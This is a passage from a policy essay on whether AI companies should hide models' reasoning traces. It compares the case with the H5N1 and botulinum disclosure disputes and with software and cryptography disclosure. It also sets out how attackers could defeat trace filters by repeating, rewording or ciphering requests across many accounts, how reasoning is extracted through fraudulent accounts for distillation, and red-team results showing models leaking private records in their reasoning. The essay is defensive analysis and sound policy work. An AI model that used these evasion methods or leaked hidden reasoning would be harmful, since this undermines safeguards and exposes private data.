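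This arithmetic is rough because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that the rate is the same for dangerous subjects as for ordinary ones. OpenAI also screens requests about weapons and cyberattacks separately, and might well close the account before the seventy-seventh attempt. But it might not suspect someone who spread the attempts over several weeks.

The two hazards also involve different people. Copying an ability takes money, computing power and engineers who know how to train a model, so companies and governments are the likely copiers. A single hazardous passage could help anyone who reads it, although it may add little to what they could find elsewhere.

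Redaction does little to prevent copying, because harmless traces can also teach attacking skills. To prevent copying, a company has to limit how many traces any customer, or group of customers acting together, can collect. This limit could still let the company show an ordinary customer an occasional raw trace on a harmless subject. The ten traces a developer might read to find a fault in a prompt would be of little use to a company that needs hundreds of thousands to copy the model.

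### What open-weight models already show

Open-weight models show their whole traces, so seeing a closed model's hidden trace would give a person, at most, whatever it adds to what they could learn from the best open model. For most requests that closed models refuse today, that addition is probably small, because open models already contain the same facts and people circulate versions edited to suppress refusals.

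The exceptions are subjects where the newest models can do something no open model can. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, though the advantage there may not last. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its ability to produce attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor.

Hiding a trace can still delay people who would misuse it, and how much the delay helps depends on the hazard. If a trace describes an unknown flaw in a browser, a few months may be enough for the maker to fix it and for most people to install the update, after which the passage is nearly useless to an attacker. A few months help much less with a method for making a poison, because no update can make people immune to it. In that case, the delay would help only if governments or companies used it to prepare, for example by restricting an ingredient.

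OpenAI and Anthropic would object that open models are this close behind closed ones partly because their developers copied them. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of obtaining billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. If copying does help explain the short lag, the lag should grow as protections improve, and hiding traces would achieve more than it seems to now.

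Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security, which favors strong action against distillation, says a proper test would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on science and programming, where distillation may be easiest, but that may be because their developers put more effort into those subjects. Part of the center's case is that competitive companies wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it didn't work. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show whether the lag would be eight months or two years without distillation.

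Once one developer has trained on extracted reasoning and released its model, others can distill from that model freely, without access to the closed one. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. A protection that stops 99 percent of extraction may therefore slow the first developer considerably but hardly slow those who copy from its model.

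### Is distillation theft?

Some lawyers dispute that training a competing model on another model's output is theft. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so a company would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote alone. The training can still break the company's terms of service, but breaking a contract is not theft. Trade secret law may offer more protection. It permits reverse engineering but not obtaining a secret by misrepresentation, and using fraudulent accounts to collect a model's reasoning looks a lot like misrepresentation. The law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which gives a company a legal reason to hide its model's reasoning whether or not it is dangerous.

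*The distillation panic* calls distillation a standard technique and says that using closed models for it has always been a grey area. Its author helps build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, which learned from both open and closed models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied that AI companies generally distill. The American security agencies also called the technique legitimate. They objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and getting around the providers' controls.

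Authors and publishers have their own reason to be unsympathetic. *distilling the arguments down*, an essay from a newsletter on AI and copyright, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's complaints about distillation with those of writers whose work the companies used without permission to build competing products. When OpenAI first complained about DeepSeek in early 2025, so many people mocked it that the companies went quiet for a while. The essay adds that investors were worried too, because easy distillation would mean no lab could keep its models' abilities to itself.

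OpenAI's new usage policies, which took effect on the day of its November report, support the critics who see a commercial motive. They forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to build a substitute for OpenAI's own, including for writing training tasks, grading and selecting data. The ban would cover a European company that planned to give its model better safeguards than OpenAI's. A rule aimed only at unsafe copies could have exempted developers who met a safety standard. Such a standard would be difficult to write and enforce, which may partly explain why OpenAI didn't try.

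The companies have also used distillation to argue for laws that would hurt their rivals. OpenAI supports sanctions on foreign groups that extract American models' capabilities, along with tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that distillation makes China's progress look more independent than it is, and the controls less effective than they are. Both companies may believe their arguments, but they also stand to gain from the policies.

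The danger can be real even if companies also have a commercial motive for hiding reasoning. Outsiders can test whether copies are less safe than their originals, at least when the copies have open weights. An evaluator could give the same dangerous requests to Claude and to the models whose developers Anthropic accuses of copying it, then compare how often they comply and how useful their help is. If the suspected copies complied far more often and were nearly as capable, there would be a strong safety case for protecting large collections of traces, but not for hiding an individual harmless trace from the customer who paid for it.

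## How has science handled findings that could be used for harm?

Biologists and computer security researchers have often had to decide whether to publish a finding that could help someone do harm. In most of the well-known cases, they eventually published it. Withholding details temporarily worked best when defenders could get those details or manage without them, and when someone had decided in advance what would end the secrecy. The most famous case in biology, a pair of bird flu papers from 2011, met neither condition.

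| Case | Who decided | Who had the full details in the meantime | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | The authors and two journals, on the advice of a US government board | The authors, editors, reviewers, some officials and a small World Health Organization meeting | The board changed its advice after three months, and the journals published in full |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013–2014 | The authors and a journal, after consulting US agencies | The discoverers; a few other laboratories later got the bacterium | Other government scientists sequenced it again and published |
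| Ordinary software flaws | Usually whoever finds the flaw | The finder and the software's maker | A fix, or a deadline set in advance |
| Attack on HAWK, July 2026 | Anthropic | Anyone, once Anthropic published | Anthropic published openly |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the US government | The companies and at least two governments | No announced date or condition |

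### Two bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. It did not pass easily from person to person. In 2011 two research groups showed that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. Some respected virologists had thought it could never spread that way between mammals.

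Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus until it passed between ferrets through the air. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the mutations in the altered virus all existed in natural strains, though not all in the same one, so the virus may already have been on its way to spreading like this. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made a hybrid. His group combined hemagglutinin, a surface protein, from an H5N1 virus with other genes from an H1N1 virus. The hybrid spread between ferrets in droplets but killed none of them, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.)

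Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so the main finding was public before the board reviewed the manuscripts.

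In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over publication. The US health department agreed and passed the board's recommendations to the authors and editors.

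Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" make a similar virus, and raised the possibility of a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. They thought society would benefit mostly from learning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, since knowing this was enough to justify preparing for it. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* adds that the board also worried about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work, though this was a secondary concern at first.

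Fouchier wanted to publish everything. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes his argument that scientists monitoring flu in affected countries needed to know the exact mutations, so that if they found them in the field, their governments could act aggressively to stamp out the outbreak. He accepted that terrorists might misuse biology, but thought they had many easier and probably more effective options than engineering H5N1.

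His argument about terrorists is plausible, because an amateur group would struggle to repeat work that leading virologists needed years of training to do. But the board had also named governments, and a state laboratory might find the work much easier. The argument about monitoring is stronger, because it was about people who needed the details the board wanted to cut.

### The search for a way to share the full text

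The board's plan depended on getting the full papers to those people. In December 2011, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to anyone who legitimately needed them.

This was a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. The researchers got their virus samples through a World Health Organization (WHO) network. Under a framework that WHO's member states adopted in 2011, countries share flu viruses and the recipients share the resulting benefits. On December 30, WHO warned that the new research must not undermine that agreement. A country that had supplied samples could reasonably object to having to apply to the US government to read what scientists had learned from them.

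On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment to give governments time to find a solution. In February, WHO brought 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, to Geneva for two days. They read the full and redacted versions of each paper under tight security.

The participants asked who would qualify for the full text, which organization would decide, how to send it securely and whether it would stay confidential. They found no practical arrangement that could be ready in time. The readers were spread across many countries with different laws, and each additional reader made a leak more likely. Some participants also noted that neither research group had used novel methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. If so, redaction would have kept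 the details from the many people who couldn't have misused them, including officials who needed to judge the danger, and done much less to stop a skilled virologist.

Participants at the meeting concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers because public health workers needed the results urgently. They preferred full publication, but only after WHO and others had explained the research to the public and reviewed the safety conditions for further work. They asked the researchers to continue their pause until then. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, supported the outcome. He said that US officials had worked hard on a system for sharing redacted information but had run into all kinds of difficulties, and that he should not be the final judge of such questions.

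The participants thought the world might need a system for controlled sharing in future, but that nobody could build one while two finished papers were waiting. This makes the case weaker evidence against tiered access than it first appears, because the attempt that failed was to invent such a system within weeks.

### The reversal

The board met again on March 29 and 30, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised and clarified their papers. Its members saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature and attended a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

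The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The board supported open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant and near-term danger, or the potential harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers passed this test. As they read the data, the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The new field data had persuaded them that knowing specific mutations could improve monitoring and help governments choose vaccine stocks. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed to protect their people.

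Unlike the majority, the six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain, so his paper could directly enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because H5N1 might evolve in nature by another route, and monitors who concentrated on Fouchier's mutations might miss the ones that mattered. In any case, they thought existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

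Their point about monitoring was a serious reply to Fouchier, because a list of mutations is useful only to a country that samples its birds and sequences the viruses quickly. The disagreement about lethality is harder to assess. Eighteen experts with full access read the same paper and split two to one on how dangerous the virus was, which suggests the decision depended a good deal on who sat on the board.

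In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributes the change to a better understanding of the public health implications. He and his colleagues had been able to explain how few mutations the hemagglutinin of circulating viruses needed to support spread through droplets. The majority of the board evidently thought this finding made the threat of a natural pandemic more pressing, though it could equally have alarmed them, because a short list of changes is easier to copy.

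On April 20, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. The Dutch government conducted its own review, required an export licence for Fouchier's paper, and granted it later that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. No known attack has been based on either paper. This is only weak evidence that the twelve were right, since even the dissenters would not have expected an attack in any particular year.

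The board still wanted a way to share sensitive findings with selected readers, and it urged the government to build one quickly. It expected results that researchers and health officials would need but that nobody should publish widely, and the next such result appeared eighteen months later.

### The toxin that turned out to be treatable

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the paralyzing poison that causes botulism. They had found it in bacteria from a sick infant. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and nobody had reported a new type in more than 40 years. The team called the new one type H. In mouse experiments, none of the antitoxins for the seven known types neutralized it.

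The scientists published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the toxin's genetic sequence, so that no one could use it to make the toxin before there was a treatment. They proposed the omission themselves. The journal normally requires authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but its editors made an exception after the team consulted several federal agencies, including the FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Scientific American* contrasted this with the fight over H5N1, because this time authors, editors and officials all agreed.

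According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the journal planned to publish the withheld sequence once someone had developed an effective antitoxin. A deputy editor, David Hooper, saw no drawback apart from the delay. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and NSABB member, thought the approach had merit because scientists otherwise had to choose between publishing to everyone and formal classification. He warned that it would gain only limited time, and that withholding data casually or often would endanger research.

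Other botulism researchers soon objected because the California laboratory had kept the bacterium as well as the sequence, so nobody else could check whether the toxin was new or how dangerous it was. According to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014), the CDC waited two years for the strain. When its scientists tested the strain, they found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked against its toxin.

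The toxin was a natural hybrid. The part that cuts a protein in nerve cells resembled type F, but the larger part that the immune system recognizes was very similar to type A, so antibodies against type A could block it. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin confirmed this in mice and in nerve cells. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team got a different result because it used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker.

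Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, fourteen months after the original papers. No one had yet published evidence that existing antitoxins worked, but the scientists knew of the CDC's preliminary results. They had to sequence the bacterium again because California's version was still unavailable to the wider research community.

The California team's mouse tests gave it a reasonable case for caution. If the toxin had resisted every treatment, releasing the sequence at once could have been a grave mistake. But the team overestimated the danger, and restricting the strain and the sequence made the error harder for others to find. An early test by a second laboratory would probably have ended the secrecy much sooner, without giving the sequence to the public.

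Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the NSABB, reached a similar judgment in a commentary that CIDRAP describes. He praised the authors and the journal for warning the public while removing the dangerous part. He also approved of sending the strain only to government-vetted laboratories, although he thought this could have happened sooner, perhaps before publication. But he objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. He thought the scientists could have shared it confidentially under the kind of contract laboratories already use to exchange materials.

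Keim also worried about motives, because a laboratory with the only copy of a new toxin has an advantage over its competitors. He suggested that a third party with no conflict of interest could manage such data, or that the agreement could set a date for releasing it. The California department replied that it seldom dealt with agents of this kind and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. That is a fair explanation for its initial caution, but not for the CDC's long wait.

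*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* uses the flu and botulinum cases to argue that existing security practices, which developed mainly to control dangerous materials, are poorly suited to controlling information. It recommends that scientists look for hazards before starting research, ask how much a result would help well-meaning people as well as attackers, and then disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages attackers. By that test, sending the botulinum sequence to a few antitoxin researchers would have been better than publishing it or withholding it entirely.

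### Rules on publication

The limit of two options that Relman complained about comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and says this research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires the government to control federally funded research of this kind, it should do so by classifying it. Unclassified results stay open unless a law provides otherwise.

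This protects scientists from officials who might press them to keep a result quiet without taking responsibility for classifying it. But classification would have worked poorly for the flu papers. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, and the people who most needed his data were in Asian and Middle Eastern laboratories, where hardly anyone would have had an American security clearance.

In 2001, Australian scientists reported accidentally making a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice, and someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. In 2003, a group that included the editors of *Science* and *Nature* issued a joint statement on publication and security. It affirmed that papers need enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but said an editor might occasionally conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefits. In that case, the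 authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it.

The statement did not explain how an editor would judge the danger or who else could see what the journal had removed. An editor can find experts on influenza but has no access to intelligence about who might want to misuse the virus, so it is understandable that Alberts was reluctant to make the final decision in 2012.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed that review begin much earlier, before experiments start. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve such review, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. It also recommended an expert advisory board, and the government set up the National Science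 Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that year. The report left decisions about publication largely to scientists and journals.

The flu experiments clearly fitted the Fink report's list, but the board saw them only when the papers were ready to publish. In March 2012 the board complained that this was too late. That same month, the US government released a policy requiring agencies to review the projects they funded for dual-use risks while the research was under way. Later policies extended the review to universities and to work that might create pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

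The government combined these rules in a 2024 policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. President Trump ordered a replacement that month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, his order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than a year after the order. NIH announced it to researchers eight days later in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

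The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or has similar effects, and that could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences "could include an information hazard", so a project can count as dangerous partly because of what people would learn from it. A single national body must review any project that might meet the definition before an agency can fund it. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.

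The policy is much weaker on publication. As a condition of their funding, scientists may have to follow a plan for managing sensitive information, including telling a journal about the risks before submitting a paper. Journals have no new duties, only suggestions that they "should consider" setting up a review procedure and "could consider" giving risky papers extra scrutiny. The policy does not create the system the NSABB requested in 2012 for sharing details with selected readers.

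This may matter less if the government never funds the riskiest experiments, because there will be no paper to redact. But the ban does not yet cover privately funded work, and it excludes most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The ban would probably cover Fouchier and Kawaoka's experiments today, which would mean losing the monitoring benefits that persuaded twelve board members.

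The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous remains in force until both are in place.

### Delayed disclosure of software flaws

Computer security researchers have a more settled practice, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details later, so that the maker has time to fix it.

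Researchers who find a software flaw must decide how long to wait before publishing it. Until the maker fixes the flaw, users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it, and a maker that faces no deadline may be slow. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, therefore adopted a policy in 2021 that normally gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the release, so that people have time to install the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days end.

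A deadline like this can expose users when a fix is unusually difficult. But it also prevents the maker from keeping the flaw secret just to avoid embarrassment, and it eventually lets other researchers study the flaw. Neither the bird flu board nor the California laboratory set a comparable deadline.

Even a short delay can fail if experts guess what is missing. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He worked in secret with the main software makers, who released their fixes together in July, and he planned to explain the flaw at a conference a month later. Within two weeks of the release, another researcher guessed the main idea and published it, and a security firm that knew the details then briefly posted them. The participants in Geneva predicted much the same for the flu papers. Kaminsky's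 secrecy still achieved most of its purpose, because the fixes were available before the details came out.

Unlike flu monitors, software users can also protect themselves without understanding the flaw, because they only have to install an update. The maker is often the only defender who needs the details. In the flu case, defenders around the world needed the same list of mutations that an attacker would want, so it was much harder to help them without also helping attackers.

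### Anthropic publishes one attack and withholds another

Cryptography falls between these cases. A company can replace a weak cipher without knowing exactly how to break it, but replacing one across the internet takes years. Cryptographers also rely on public attempts to break their systems, because they come to trust a cipher when those attempts fail.

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether it was altered. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was evaluating HAWK as a possible standard that would withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits the attack to researchers working with Claude Mythos Preview. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that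 the model completed the research in about 60 hours.

Publication carried little risk because no system in use depended on HAWK. NIST learned of the weakness before it could adopt the scheme. PostQuantum.com reported in September that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

Openness also let outsiders check the result. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), explains that this was unusually easy for the attack on HAWK. Anthropic could share its code, and anyone could run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered the keys. The attack Anthropic published at the same time on a shortened form of the widely used AES cipher is harder to verify, because it only made an existing method faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but a human expert may still have to confirm that it proves the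 right statement.

Anthropic and OpenAI took the opposite approach in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings do not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

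Days earlier, on November 30, Anthropic had published other AI-assisted research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of those standards. To use those results against current systems, an attacker would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. In these three cases, at least, Anthropic has published attacks that threaten nothing now in use and withheld those that might. That approach is close to the NSABB's 2012 test of direct and near-term misuse.

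The companies could give useful advice without revealing the weaknesses. They urged everyone to move to the newer standards, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) had done three days before, and brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. A bank can follow that advice without knowing which algorithm is weak, though knowing would help it decide which systems to replace first.

But secrecy also caused alarm. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire while the details stayed secret. People feared that RSA, which protects much of online finance, was badly weakened or completely broken, and that banks might be vulnerable within days. Bloomingbit relayed a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version. If that is right, the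 companies might have prevented much of the alarm by saying so, but each algorithm they rule out also narrows an attacker's search.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published her view the day before the joint statement, which cites it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports disclosing such discoveries carefully, particularly when defenders need time to assess and fix the problem, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that a pause would not prevent adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, because these will not stay within one country or a few laboratories. According to Digg, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells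 encryption products.

Her distinction is sound, but she attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent review, and outside cryptographers cannot review a discovery whose details are secret. They have to trust the companies' assurance that the newer standards are unaffected, much as botulism researchers had to trust the California laboratory. The companies' assurance has better support than the laboratory's did, because two companies found weaknesses separately and The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A small group of independent cryptographers could strengthen that support by examining the mathematics under a confidentiality agreement, as the Geneva participants did with the flu papers.

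The joint statement also gives no date or condition for publishing the details. The natural time would be after most important systems have switched to the newer standards, but old equipment may keep using the weak algorithms for years. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, the switch will not protect messages already intercepted and stored. The companies would then have to decide how long other people's old secrets need protecting, and they may not be the right ones to judge.

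## Which lessons carry over, and what policy do they support?

The cases from biology and computer security support cutting dangerous passages out of traces, showing the rest, and giving the full text to people who can show they need it. They offer little support for hiding every trace from every customer. But the flu and botulinum researchers were mainly trying to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it. AI companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models, and cutting out dangerous passages does almost nothing to prevent that.

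### How a trace differs from a paper

The US biosecurity board spent months on two flu papers, and its members still disagreed about how dangerous one of them was. Nobody can review reasoning traces that carefully, because models write millions of them and software has to decide within seconds what each reader gets. So while an editor can hope to get each paper right, a company has to choose a rule in advance and accept that it will make some mistakes every day.

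A paper also has authors who did the work and reviewers who checked it. Readers could trust that the mutations in Fouchier's paper worked because his group had watched the altered virus spread between ferrets. Nobody has tried the steps in a reasoning trace, and the model may have abandoned them a paragraph later. A dangerous passage is therefore usually less useful to an attacker in a trace than in a paper. Computer code is an exception, because an attacker can run it to find out immediately whether it works.

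When a journal cuts a method from a paper, a scientist who needs it can write to the author, who can ask who they are and why they want it. A trace has no author to ask those questions, but anyone can send the request again and get a new trace. The wording will be different, so the filter may miss it, and an attacker can use any version. An investigator needs the exact trace that a model wrote before it deleted a database. Repeating the request won't reproduce that trace, so she can't get it back unless someone kept the original.

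Scientists and AI companies also have different incentives. Scientists usually gain from publishing, so an outside board is most useful when it argues for caution, but an outside reviewer of AI companies, which gain from secrecy, would be most useful when arguing for disclosure. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each concluded that Chinese firms broke their terms of service by using their models to train competing ones. The companies may well be right, but they wrote the terms, decided that the terms had been broken and chose how much evidence to publish.

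### Who gains from the dangerous part?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. It was a response to a dispute about the language model GPT-2. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on computer security to argue that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

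Shevlane and Dafoe replied that such arguments work for software flaws because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone. Other fields lack such a quick fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since plans for a centrifuge don't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

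The first factors in their method are whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication is most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. The other factors are whether defenders already know about the problem, whether a fix exists and how hard it would be to spread.

In the car-theft example, a professional thief already knows which cars lack an immobilizer, and a complete novice couldn't start one even with the list, so the list mostly helps people whose skill is somewhere in between. The car owner gains nothing from it, because the answer already tells her to buy a signal-blocking pouch and a steering lock. Manufacturers could use the list to improve their cars, but they don't read her trace.

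Most dangerous passages probably fit this pattern. If a trace describes an unknown flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can fix it, but the customer who asked almost certainly can't. The AI company would do more good by reporting the flaw to the maker privately, as security researchers do. Showing the passage to the customer gives attackers a chance to read it and does very little for defence.

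Redaction is more promising for traces than it was for the flu papers. Health officials needed the same list of mutations that an attacker would want, but in a trace, the useful sentences and the dangerous ones are usually different. A developer fixing the car-advice app doesn't need the list of cars to find the sentence in which the model assumed that the family parks on the street. Some people, such as a security team testing its own network, do need the dangerous details, and a company can deal with those people separately.

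Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's other points favor more caution. They note that defensive knowledge can help an attacker, as when the design of a detection system shows how to evade it. A trace that explains why the model refused a request can help an attacker in the same way. They also consider how much skill a reader needs, and a trace may be more dangerous than a paper in this respect. Someone who couldn't follow a virology paper used to be stuck, but a reader with a muddled trace can now ask an open-weight model to explain it.

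They would also distrust the argument that hiding a trace is pointless because open-weight models show theirs. In their view, researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than excuse a publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds only a little to what is already in print. This is a good rule for a flaw that only the newest closed models can find, because every leading developer could otherwise excuse disclosing it by pointing to the others. It is less convincing for facts in models that people have already downloaded, since no company can recall those models.

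Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They were writing about research papers and deliberately left out every benefit other than security. Applied to reasoning traces, their analysis would omit most of what customers want, such as saving a developer a week of work. It can therefore justify withholding dangerous passages, but not the rest of a trace.

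### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company's models write 1,000,000 traces, 1,000 of which contain hazardous information. A filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous traces and wrongly withholds 1 percent of the harmless ones. The third row of the table replaces this filter's error rates with those of the best filter that Wu and colleagues tested in August 2026, which missed 13.7 percent of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8 percent of safe ones.

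| Policy | Hazardous traces shown | Harmless traces withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| Withhold whatever the invented filter flags | 50 | 9,990 |
| Withhold whatever the best tested filter flags | 137 | 157,842 |
| Hide everything | 0 | 999,000 |

With the invented filter, the company would show 50 hazardous traces and about 989,000 harmless ones. Hiding everything would be better only if the harm from an average leaked trace exceeded the benefit of about 19,800 harmless ones. That is possible for a working method to spread a disease, but hard to believe for the list of cars. Even with the weaker filter, customers would see 84 percent of the harmless traces.

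The assumed rate of one hazardous trace in a thousand matters a great deal, and it would be far too low for private data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) describes tests of whether models would reveal protected personal records. The records appeared only in the reasoning in 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, depending on the model. When one small model, Qwen3 8B, reasoned before answering, the share of its answers that revealed a record fell from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies revealed one in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. If one trace in ten contained such a record, the hypothetical filter would miss 5,000 of them in every million traces. Software can find addresses and passwords more reliably than it can recognize dangerous ideas,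 but the company would need a separate filter for them.

The example also doesn't account for attackers who look for leaks. It treats the 50 leaks as accidents among ordinary customers, most of whom have no use for them. If the filter misses 5 percent of hazardous traces and each attempt is independent, someone who repeats a request has an even chance of getting the passage within 14 attempts and a 90 percent chance within 45. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches a passage once will probably catch a rewording of it. But attackers can also disguise their requests, and the best of the tested filters did badly against even a simple cipher.

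A company could treat each catch as a warning and stop showing traces to an account after the third. An attacker would then have only about a 14 percent chance of getting the passage before losing access. With five accounts, the chance would be slightly better than even, so the protection depends on knowing who is behind each account.

The filter does not prevent copying. In the example it releases about 989,000 harmless traces, and DeepSeek needed 800,000 worked solutions to train six student models. A daily limit on each account would not be enough. Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the copying campaigns it reported in February 2026, and if each could read ten raw traces a day, they would collect 800,000 in less than four days.

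If hazardous information were the only concern, a company should redact selectively, unless its models could write something so dangerous that even a few leaks would be intolerable. A company worried about copying would hide nearly all the reasoning from anyone it hasn't checked. Even that doesn't achieve the zero in the table's last row, because a model can reveal its hidden reasoning in other text it writes. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now scans the inputs its models send to outside tools for hidden reasoning.

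### Cutting passages and marking the cuts

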